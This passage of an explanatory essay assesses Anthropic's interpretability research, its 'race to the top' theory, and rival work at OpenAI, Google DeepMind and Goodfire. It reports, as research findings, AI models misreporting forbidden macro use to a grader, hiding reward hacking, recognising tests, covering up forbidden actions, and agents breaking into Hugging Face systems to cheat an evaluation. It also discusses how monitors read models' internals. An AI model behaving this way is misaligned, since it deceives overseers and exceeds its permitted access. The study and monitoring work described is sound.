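# Anthropic's interpretability research as a "race to the top": the claim and the evidence

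## How is Anthropic's interpretability research supposed to change what its rivals do?

Anthropic is an AI company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six senior colleagues resigned from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in late 2020 and founded Anthropic in early 2021 (Perrigo, *Inside Anthropic*, TIME, 2024). The company is a public benefit corporation, so its board may legally weigh a social mission against returns to investors. It sells access to some of the most capable models in the world and also researches the risks of such models.

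Part of that research is interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model and why it produces its outputs. Engineers choose a language model's architecture, training data and learning algorithm, but they don't write the rules it uses to answer questions. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, and interpretability is needed because people learn almost nothing from reading those numbers. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch in which Anthropic specializes, tries to reverse-engineer the model's computations into parts that people can understand. Researchers watch which of the numbers the model computes rise and fall with particular inputs, then change some of them to see whether the model's behavior changes, much as neuroscientists record from an animal's brain and stimulate it.

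Anthropic hopes interpretability will catch problems that ordinary testing misses. A tester who only chats with a model sees only its replies, which may not reveal a problem. Amodei told Perrigo that he wanted something more like "scanning the brain instead of interviewing someone". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he uses the example of a clockwork watch. A watch that ticks normally today may still be about to fail, and someone who opens the case can see the weak part.

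The "race to the top" is Anthropic's theory of how one company's good conduct can spread. *Making AI systems you can rely on*, Anthropic's description of itself, lists starting such a race among the company's values and defines it as a dynamic in which developers must compete to build the safest and most secure systems. In a race to the bottom, companies compete to release products quickly and let safety slip. Amodei explained that danger to Perrigo with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both betray than if they both cooperate. For AI companies, betrayal means taking risks to get ahead. An appeal to conscience doesn't change the payoffs, so the careful company still loses business to the careless one. Amodei wants to change the payoffs so that staff, customers and the public reward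 the careful company and its rivals gain by copying it.

### The claim about interpretability

Amodei gave interpretability as his first example of this theory in a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Anthropic had its cofounder Chris Olah and one of its early teams work on interpretability because it thought the research would make models safer. For three or four years the work "had no commercial application whatsoever", and in late 2024 it still had none beyond some early trials. Amodei said that Anthropic shared the results publicly anyway, and that other companies then started doing interpretability research too.

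Amodei claimed that rivals built up interpretability research after Anthropic did, and that Anthropic's example led them to do it. He named no company and gave no dates to support either claim. Anthropic cannot have introduced Google or OpenAI to the subject, because Olah had worked on mechanistic interpretability at Google and then at OpenAI before Anthropic existed. It could have persuaded them to put more people and money into the research and to apply it to large language models, which Anthropic's own research focused on from the start.

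### Four channels of influence

In statements between 2024 and 2026, Amodei describes four ways Anthropic's work might influence a rival. They rely on different motives, though he does not number or separate them.

Inspiration is the least demanding of these channels. Amodei told Fridman that some companies took up the research because they were "inspired by it". This depends largely on publication, which lets a rival's researchers read a paper, repeat the experiment on their own model and extend the method without spending years finding it. On the Big Technology podcast in July 2025 (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), Amodei described a related effect inside rival companies. He was talking about responsible scaling policies, which are public commitments to tighten safeguards as models become more capable. He said some employees of other companies were already trying to get such a policy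 adopted, and Anthropic's example gave them "permission" to argue to their leaders that they should match it. He added that the same had been true of investment in interpretability. By this account, Anthropic helped people at other companies win an argument they had already begun, so they deserve part of the credit.

A company may also do interpretability research to protect its reputation. "No one wants to look like the irresponsible actor," Amodei told Fridman. This pressure works only if an audience can tell which companies do the research and cares about the difference. Even then, a small team and a few well-publicized papers might be enough to make a company look responsible. Amodei answers that he wants the practice to be real and that researchers are "sophisticated" and can see whether it is.

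That answer relies on recruitment, where researchers are the audience. Amodei said that interpretability often draws people to Anthropic, and that he tells those who accept an offer, "The other places you didn't go, tell them why you came here." By his account, those places soon have interpretability teams too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) extends the story to any responsible practice for which Anthropic is known. Once a few candidates have passed on the message, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail", and customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because many separate choices push companies in the same direction without anyone directing them. The mechanism is plausible, since a company that keeps losing good candidates for a stated reason has a strong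 incentive to remove that reason. The evidence for it in these statements is Amodei's recollection, without names or numbers.

Commercial rivalry could not have played much part in the early years, when interpretability research had produced nothing to sell. It became part of the argument in April 2025, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would try to turn the research into a business advantage and told competitors who disliked the prospect that "you too should invest more in interpretability". This incentive depends only on rivals believing that customers will pay for models whose workings someone can explain, not on goodwill or public attention.

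### What success costs Anthropic

Amodei accepted in the Fridman interview that imitation by rivals "takes away our competitive advantage", and that Anthropic then has to find something new that others are not doing. The theory therefore describes a repeating cycle in which Anthropic leads and rivals copy it. Amodei said that it does not matter who wins such a race, or even who started it, as long as the whole industry adopts better practices.

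In the November 2026 essay, Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for a company at the front of the field, because it has more influence over other companies, but that being at the front also speeds up AI development. In 2024, Perrigo reported a similar complaint from critics, who said that Anthropic's frontier models add to the competitive pressure its safety research is meant to relieve. Amodei thinks the company's record justifies the strategy, and says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

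Anthropic has publicly assessed how the theory worked for its scaling policy. Announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the original announcement in 2023, and counted this as a success. It also admitted that the policy had done little to create agreement about the risks themselves. It is much harder to tell who followed whom in interpretability research, which develops gradually, than with written policies, which have publication dates and can be compared directly.

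Amodei told the same history with a different emphasis in March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign-policy think tank. Its president, Michael Froman, said that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing, and asked for specific examples to the contrary. Amodei's first example was interpretability. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he says that Anthropic kept a team working on it for about four years, even though the work had no commercial value and the company faced "fierce commercial competition", because understanding these models is "a public good that benefits everyone". He also says that Anthropic published all of its interpretability work so that others could benefit.

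The phrase "public good" raises a difficulty for the theory. Economists use it for things everybody can enjoy whether or not they helped pay, so people often leave the paying to others. A rival could read Anthropic's papers, use whatever helps and spend nothing on research of its own. Inspiration alone does not prevent this. The other three channels are supposed to, since a company cannot win back candidates, reputation or customers just by reading papers.

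### The argument of "The Urgency of Interpretability"

Amodei made his most direct attempt to influence his rivals a month later, in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published on 24 April 2025 (Gülen, 2025, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*). He starts from the view that nobody can stop the progress of AI but people can still steer it, for instance by changing the order in which they build things. He wants interpretability to come before overwhelmingly powerful models.

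Amodei first traces many of AI's dangers to opacity. Developers who cannot see how a model reaches its decisions cannot reliably predict when it will act against their intentions. Deception is the hardest case, because testers cannot trust a deceptive model's outward behavior. He compares testing by conversation alone to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may teach you something but is not reliable. Opacity also keeps the debate about these risks unresolved, because no one can catch a model planning a deception, and the theoretical arguments convince some people completely and strike others as laughable. It makes misuse harder to prevent, because developers find "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) only by chance. And it keeps AI out of some profitable work, such as mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions.

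He proposes an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would very likely reveal a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, retrain it to fix the faults they found, and scan it again, as a doctor scans a patient before and after treatment. In a footnote, he adds that developers should treat the scan like a hidden exam and be very hesitant to train a model directly on its results, because the scan would then no longer be an independent check.

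Interpretability may also come too late. Amodei would "bet strongly" that it will reach this standard within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, interpretability would reach the standard at least three years after the systems it is meant to examine. Amodei calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to deploy such systems while totally ignorant of how they work, but he thinks partial progress is still useful because each advance helps developers find some problems.

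Anthropic's goal, which falls within that gap, is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The essay does not explain how this fits with a bet on 2030 or later. Detecting most problems may be a lower standard than the full MRI, or the goal may be a stretch.

Amodei next writes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have some interpretability efforts, but he strongly encourages them to allocate more resources. This qualifies what he had told Fridman five months earlier, since in his view rivals had taken up the research but were doing far too little of it. He then warns them that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explained decisions. He also appeals to academics and independent researchers, who can do much of this work without huge computing resources.

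One of the two things Amodei asks of governments is a light transparency rule that would make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposes a legal duty to run these tests, because the science is too young for legislators to know what to require. Disclosure would let companies learn from each other and would show the public which of them behave more responsibly. The public needs that information if concern for reputation is to change how companies behave. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency laws that Anthropic supported and that have since passed.

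Amodei's other request is for export controls on advanced chips to China. He argues that if democratic countries hold a lead of even one or two years, they could use part of it to let interpretability catch up before they build the most powerful systems. He doubted at the time that companies within those countries would slow down for safety's sake. By September 2026 he was asking them to do so, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks has time to keep up (Amodei, 2026).

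### A public good and a competitive edge

Within about six weeks, Amodei described interpretability both as a public good that Anthropic gives away and as a source of advantage that its competitors should worry about. These descriptions can both be true, because Anthropic can publish its methods and still have the most practice in using them, the best tools for running them on its own models and the first products built on them. A rival can close that lead by investing. The July 2025 interview supports this reading, since Amodei says there that Anthropic lets other companies copy its interpretability research even though the research sometimes brings commercial advantages. Under the race-to-the-top theory, the best outcome is that competitors invest because they fear falling behind, Anthropic loses its advantage, and models across the industry become easier to inspect.

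All of this depends on Anthropic continuing to publish its interpretability results once they are worth money. In the same interview, the host, Alex Kantrowitz, asked why Claude was so good at writing code, and Amodei answered that Anthropic does not talk about that externally. Near the end, he said that the company releases all of its safety work openly. Interpretability clearly belonged with the work Anthropic releases while nobody would pay for it. If it starts to win customers, Anthropic will have a reason to withhold some of it, and its rivals would then have a stronger motive to catch up but less published work to learn from.

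## What has Anthropic published, and how well do the methods work?

Rivals would copy Anthropic's interpretability methods only if they were useful, and the first results were modest. Amodei recalls that in 2021 the company's researchers worked out some basic mathematics for studying language models and found simple mechanisms for copying text and continuing patterns. They also tried to interpret individual neurons, small units that each output a single number. Earlier work on image models had found neurons that responded to cars or to wheels. A few neurons in language models were similarly easy to interpret, but most responded to a mix of unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites).

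### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Anthropic explains the jumble as superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons. The model represents each concept as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular mix of neuron activity, instead of using a separate neuron for each. Suppose a model has only two neurons, so two numbers describe its activations. With one neuron per concept, it could store two concepts, in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). It can add a third along (0.6, 0.8), but then each neuron responds to two different concepts, and someone watching only the first neuron can't tell which of its two is present. This works as long as few concepts are active at once, because the overlaps then seldom cause confusion.

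A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It rewrites an activation as a combination of features from a large learned set, then rebuilds the activation from that combination. Training reduces a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here x is the original activation, x̂ is the rebuilt one, and each f is the strength of one feature, which can't be negative. The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between x and x̂. The second part adds λ for every unit of feature strength, which favors explanations that use few features.

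With the two neurons and three directions above, an SAE can rebuild the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly in more than one way. It can use the third feature at strength 2, since 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). With λ = 0.1, the penalty is then 0.1 × 2 = 0.20. It can also use the first two features at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, but the penalty is then 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28. Both have zero reconstruction error, so the penalty gives the single feature the lower loss. The penalty also slightly distorts feature strengths. Lowering the third feature's strength from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 of error but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so an SAE with this loss tends to understate how strongly a feature is present.

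In practice nobody knows the directions beforehand, so training has to find them along with the strengths. Someone must then work out what each feature represents, usually by looking at the passages that activate it most. Anthropic uses another AI model for much of this labeling.

### From a toy model to Claude

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tried the method on a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the design behind today's language models. They wanted each feature to be "monosemantic", or to have only one meaning. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, they split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

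That left open whether the method would work on a model people use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a medium-sized commercial model. According to the abstract of a later version (2026), the largest SAE had 34 million features, all read from the middle of the model. Many features were surprisingly general. They responded to a concept in several languages, in concrete cases and abstract discussion, and in images, although the researchers had trained the SAEs on text alone.

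The best-known demonstration involved a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic artificially increased the feature's activation, and the resulting "Golden Gate Claude" brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This showed that the feature affected what the model wrote and was not merely correlated with the concept.

The obvious weakness was incomplete coverage. Amodei estimated in 2025 that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would put the roughly 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet at about 3% of the total. That percentage is a guess, because nobody can count the missing features.

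More recently, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project in Anthropic's fellowship program, argued that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work, including Anthropic's, had assumed. In models whose weights anyone can download, the neurons Shone and Dunlap picked generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Using the neurons to steer the models' behavior worked about as well as trained methods. If these results hold in larger models, researchers may be able to avoid some of the expense of training SAEs.

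### Tracing circuits

A list of features doesn't explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on circuits, the groups of connected features that carry out steps of a computation. Anthropic's interpretability research site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, describes the first as a way to trace the computation behind a model's response to a single prompt. The second applied that method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

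Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". The model goes through the intermediate step instead of recalling a memorized answer. The researchers also found that Haiku plans ahead when writing poetry. When it had to follow a line ending in "grab it", candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were present in its activations before it began the second line.

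Anthropic released code for circuit tracing that May, but the method is slow and each trace covers only one prompt. A month after the papers came out, Amodei wrote that the team had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that he expected a model to contain millions. The team planned to automate the search but had not yet done so.

### Turning activations into text

By 2026 Anthropic was putting much of its effort into tools that give answers in plain English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to describe an activation in writing, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more reward the first copy gets.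 Like an SAE, the method aims for accurate reconstruction, but it represents the activation with a few paragraphs of text instead of feature strengths.

The researchers score reconstruction on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Their trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8. A good score doesn't guarantee a true description, since nothing in the objective rewards accuracy or even readability, and the two copies might develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

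The tool has helped with real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept mentioning that the user was really a Russian speaker, long before any Russian appeared in the output. This led the team to look for, and find, faulty training examples that paired an English translation of a prompt with a response still in the original language. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model, used a macro although its instructions forbade them, then added a line to its script declaring that it had used none. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned.

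Safety testers especially want to know when a model recognizes that it is being tested, because it may then behave better than in normal use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the tool on transcripts from 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6. On 10 of them, the tool's descriptions pointed to such awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. In ordinary coding sessions the figure was 4% (2 of 50 transcripts), and both transcripts were about designing evaluations. Nobody can directly observe what a model "believes", so the researchers also varied the conditions and found that more realistic prompts lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged. The numbers are useful for comparing tests but don't give the true rate. On one test, where a model can blackmail an engineer, the tool detected less awareness than Opus 4.6 openly expressed,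 because the researchers had sampled only 50 points in each long response.

The descriptions also contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Such errors are common, and more training doesn't make them rarer. The researchers put more trust in broad themes and in claims that recur at several points in a text. That seems sensible, but they could test these rules only on claims about the input, which can be checked by reading it. It is still unknown how often the tool is wrong about a model's internal reasoning, which is what a safety team cares about.

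The most demanding test was an audit. Other researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had an AI agent investigate it. With the text tool, the agent could find the root cause without seeing the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the experiment. They turned up features for individual quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but did not reveal the idea that connected them.

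This result is encouraging for the new tool. However, when the agent could search the early training data containing the planted documents, plain search worked well and the tool added nothing. The result also depended on where in the model the activations came from. When the tool was trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model, its output mentioned some of the quirks but never the underlying cause.

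### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic introduced a second way of reading activations as words, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026), the lens measures how an activation tends to affect a model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts. It then lists words for the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize". Many of these words never appear in the output, but they seem to name the ideas the model is working with at that moment. *A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) compares these ideas to the small part of brain activity that a person can consciously report.

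The averaging is a weak point because the original lens counts every position in a text equally, even though some give very noisy measurements. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort activations into clusters, compute a Jacobian for each, and learn weights that mostly exclude the bad clusters. Their version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than the original did, but they ask readers to treat the result like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

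### What outsiders can use

Besides its papers, Anthropic has released training code for the text tool and finished versions of it for popular open models, which outsiders can try on the Neuronpedia website. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their code, lenses and a demonstration. *J-Space*, an explainer on the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, uses this material to reproduce a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model.

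Outsiders did not get access to Claude's internals. Academics can repeat the experiments on an open model, but they can't rerun the audit of Opus 4.6 or check the team's reading of Mythos Preview. Rivals can still use the methods on their own models, so the restriction does less harm to the race to the top than to independent verification. The public has to take Anthropic's word for the results on its most capable models.

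### The change of direction in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. Lindsey writes that its main focus had been a long-term attempt to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research on model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

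Part of the reason is that the complete account has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is going well. The need for interpretability has also become more pressing. Safety teams rely heavily on reading a model's outputs and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before answering. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models write down less of their reasoning, safety teams will have to examine their internals to follow it. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

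Anthropic now runs white-box monitors, which read a model's activations as well as its outputs, on models in production. Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A Chinese commentary on the update, Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), adds that the monitors can already catch some problems that other monitoring misses and warn when a model's internal reasoning looks abnormal. The British government's AI Security Institute likewise cautions in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

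Anthropic had aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. That deadline is four weeks away if "by 2027" means the start of the year, and a little over a year away if it means the end. The change of direction probably helps, since a monitor can detect a problem without anyone fully understanding the model. But a tool doesn't yet detect problems reliably if its own makers won't use it as a main defense. It is harder to judge whether it detects most problems, because Anthropic has never specified what would count as most, and the successes above are individual cases and one planted flaw. On this evidence, the goal looks out of reach by the start of 2027 and doubtful by the end.

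### Was full reverse-engineering a mistake?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that mechanistic interpretability is misguided. They see large models as complex systems that nobody can explain part by part in a way simple enough for a person to follow. They would rather researchers start from high-level patterns in a model's activity, as scientists do with other complex systems.

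Events since then have mostly supported their view of the original ambition. Anthropic has made full reverse-engineering a lower priority, and Google DeepMind's team had already turned from it to what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) calls "pragmatic interpretability". But Anthropic has not given up on the older tools. In June, *Circuits Updates* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) described continuing work on new kinds of SAE.

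The best reply is that partial understanding can be useful. The team traced Opus 4.6's stray Russian to faulty training data without fully understanding the model, and could confirm the diagnosis by finding the data. They also used SAE features and circuit tracing, both from the earlier research, to check the text tool's explanation of why the model had ignored a calculator's wrong answer.

This reply works better when the tools are used to find faults than to rule them out. Researchers can check whether a problem flagged by a tool is real. But if the tool finds nothing, the model may be sound, or the researchers may have read the wrong layer, as would have happened in the Haiku audit.

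## What did OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others do?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic's main rivals, have both published interpretability research since 2023. OpenAI has produced a few notable papers, with long gaps between them. Google DeepMind has released more that outside researchers can use. It also scaled back its research on sparse autoencoders well before Anthropic changed its priorities.

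### OpenAI's papers from 2023 to 2025

In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, an attempt to automate the slow work of finding out what each neuron responds to. They showed GPT-4 passages of text, along with how strongly a neuron in the older GPT-2 had activated on each word, and asked it for a short explanation. They then gave GPT-4 only the explanation and had it predict the neuron's activations on other text. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the explanation scored, up to a maximum of 1.

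OpenAI's explanations covered 307,200 neurons, but only a little over 1,000 neurons, or about 1 in 300, got an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Superposition is one likely reason, because no short explanation fits a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. OpenAI released its code and the explanations five months before Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*.

OpenAI's next large result came in June 2024, about two weeks after Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Their SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation and sets the rest to zero. This replaced the penalty on feature strength, which causes an SAE to underestimate how strongly a feature is present.

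When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Even 16 million features therefore left out much of what GPT-4 uses. OpenAI published the code, SAEs for GPT-2 and a website for browsing features, but not the SAE for GPT-4.

By then OpenAI had disbanded the team behind much of this work. It had set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems far smarter than people, and automated interpretability was part of the plan. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike joined Anthropic the same month. The GPT-4 paper lists both as co-authors.

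OpenAI continued to publish interpretability research, but on a smaller scale. In June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used SAEs to study why a model trained to give bad advice on one subject starts to behave badly on others. They found a feature associated with morally dubious characters, and could strengthen or weaken the bad behavior by turning the feature up or down.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained new small models rather than untangling a finished one. They fixed almost all of the connections at zero, so each neuron could interact with only a few others. They could then follow the whole circuit that one model used to finish a line of Python code by closing a quotation with the same mark that opened it. Early in the model, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single marks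 from double. An attention step, which moves information between positions in a text, then copies the type of mark to the end of the line.

For the tasks they tested, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But sparse models need far more computing power than ordinary ones to reach the same ability, so nobody can yet build a competitive product this way. The work shows that readable models are possible at a small scale, but not whether they are possible at the scale of models like GPT-4.

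### The Goodfire talks

OpenAI's most expensive idea was to buy outside expertise. Goodfire is a startup that sells tools for examining what happens inside AI models. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic as an investor in Goodfire's April 2025 funding round, which took place the same month Amodei urged rivals to invest more. By February 2026, investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

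In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for at least four times that valuation. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times over the summer, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI.

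In Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues report a clear signal in models' activations that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. They built tools that can detect the signal while a model is working. They also discuss an incident in July in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation.

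Altman was especially interested in Nick Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata co-authored OpenAI's 2023 paper on neurons and later moved to Goodfire. In October 2026 he published a 26,000-word blog post arguing that researchers have misread the apparent tangle inside neural networks. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes the main example, a neuron in an early image model that responds to both cars and cats. Cammarata argues that this neuron, which seems to mix unrelated concepts, detects a V shape that both contain.

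If many neurons were like this, superposition would be a smaller obstacle than researchers had thought, but one neuron in an old image model is weak evidence for that. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

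### What Goodfire will do at OpenAI

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Goodfire turned down the purchase because it thought it could be more valuable in another role. The two companies agreed to work together instead. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four organizations that would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The others are Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which all test AI systems for dangerous behavior.

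Mowshowitz quotes the terms. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own software to analyze the internals of models. Its main job is to monitor training runs, debug them and help with alignment. Depending on what each assessment needs, OpenAI gives the four organizations some of the resources its own researchers have:

- saved versions of models from different points in training
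- source code, and the data used for training and evaluation
- monitoring systems and technical documentation
- discussions with the staff responsible for the work

Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, to help them make its models safer. Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns as the work goes on. Apollo has made a firmer commitment to publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limits, including questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable.

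Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and is glad that OpenAI is getting the help. That seems right, given the quoted terms. The agreement gives an outside company unusual access to the internals of OpenAI's models, but the public will learn about problems only if Goodfire publishes them. The work had barely begun by early December, so there were no results to judge.

### Google DeepMind's open tools

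Google DeepMind's largest contribution was Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs that it released in July 2024 for other researchers to study. The SAEs have over 30 million features in total, although many overlap. They cover Gemma 2, a family of Google models whose weights anyone can download. According to DeepMind, the project used about 15% of the computing power needed to train the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly as much data as a million copies of English Wikipedia.

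Few universities could afford this. Because both the models and the SAEs are public, anyone can also check or repeat DeepMind's results, which isn't possible with Anthropic's SAEs for Claude. DeepMind released a successor, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025. It covers every size of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters, and includes both SAEs and tools for tracing circuits. DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to make it.

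### The negative results of March 2025

Between these releases, DeepMind's interpretability team concluded that SAEs were less useful than it had hoped. The team had spent much of 2024 improving them, mainly by lowering the reconstruction error for a given number of active features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by team lead Neel Nanda and colleagues, later said that this work had taught them little about whether SAEs were useful, because nobody knew how low the error had to be.

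So they tried a practical task, which was to detect when a user has a harmful purpose. The comparison method was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in the field. It calculates a score from a model's activations:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x is one number in an activation. The probe learns each weight w and the constant b from labeled examples, and a score above some threshold counts as a detection. The SAE version uses the same formula, but the x's are feature strengths and only a few of the weights can be nonzero.

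*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, published in March 2025, reported that probes using SAE features handled unfamiliar prompts worse than an ordinary probe. The team had expected the opposite, because an ordinary probe can learn any accidental pattern in its training examples, while a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have to rely on the concept itself. The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt it had not been trained on, including jailbreaks. A probe with a single SAE feature couldn't even fit its training examples. A probe with about 20 features could, and it also did well on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

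Unfamiliar prompts matter most to a company monitoring its users, because people who want to misuse a model keep inventing new ones. The team made SAEs a lower priority as a result. Nanda and colleagues thought the technique did too little to justify how much the field was investing in it, though they stress that they did not consider it useless.

One task can't settle a method's value, but other tests gave similar results. Nanda argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what is going on inside a model, but that simpler tools do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Anthropic's Haiku audit partly fits this pattern, since SAEs found individual quirks but not their cause.

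### Neel Nanda and the turn to "pragmatic interpretability"

In July 2025 Nanda told Robert Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. He had once thought the field had a small chance of enormous success, and now thought it had a large chance of being moderately useful. He said it could help catch deceptive models with medium reliability, as one of several layers of protection, but could never prove that a model was safe, because even if researchers understood 90% of the model, deception might be in the other 10%.

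Nanda also worries about how easily researchers fool themselves. In one well-known experiment, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower, which suggested that the edit had replaced the old fact. Later work indicated that the edit had only added a stronger one that overrode it. If a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could answer "Rome".

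On 1 December 2025, Nanda announced that the team had switched to "pragmatic interpretability". In their post on the change, Nanda and colleagues give these reasons:

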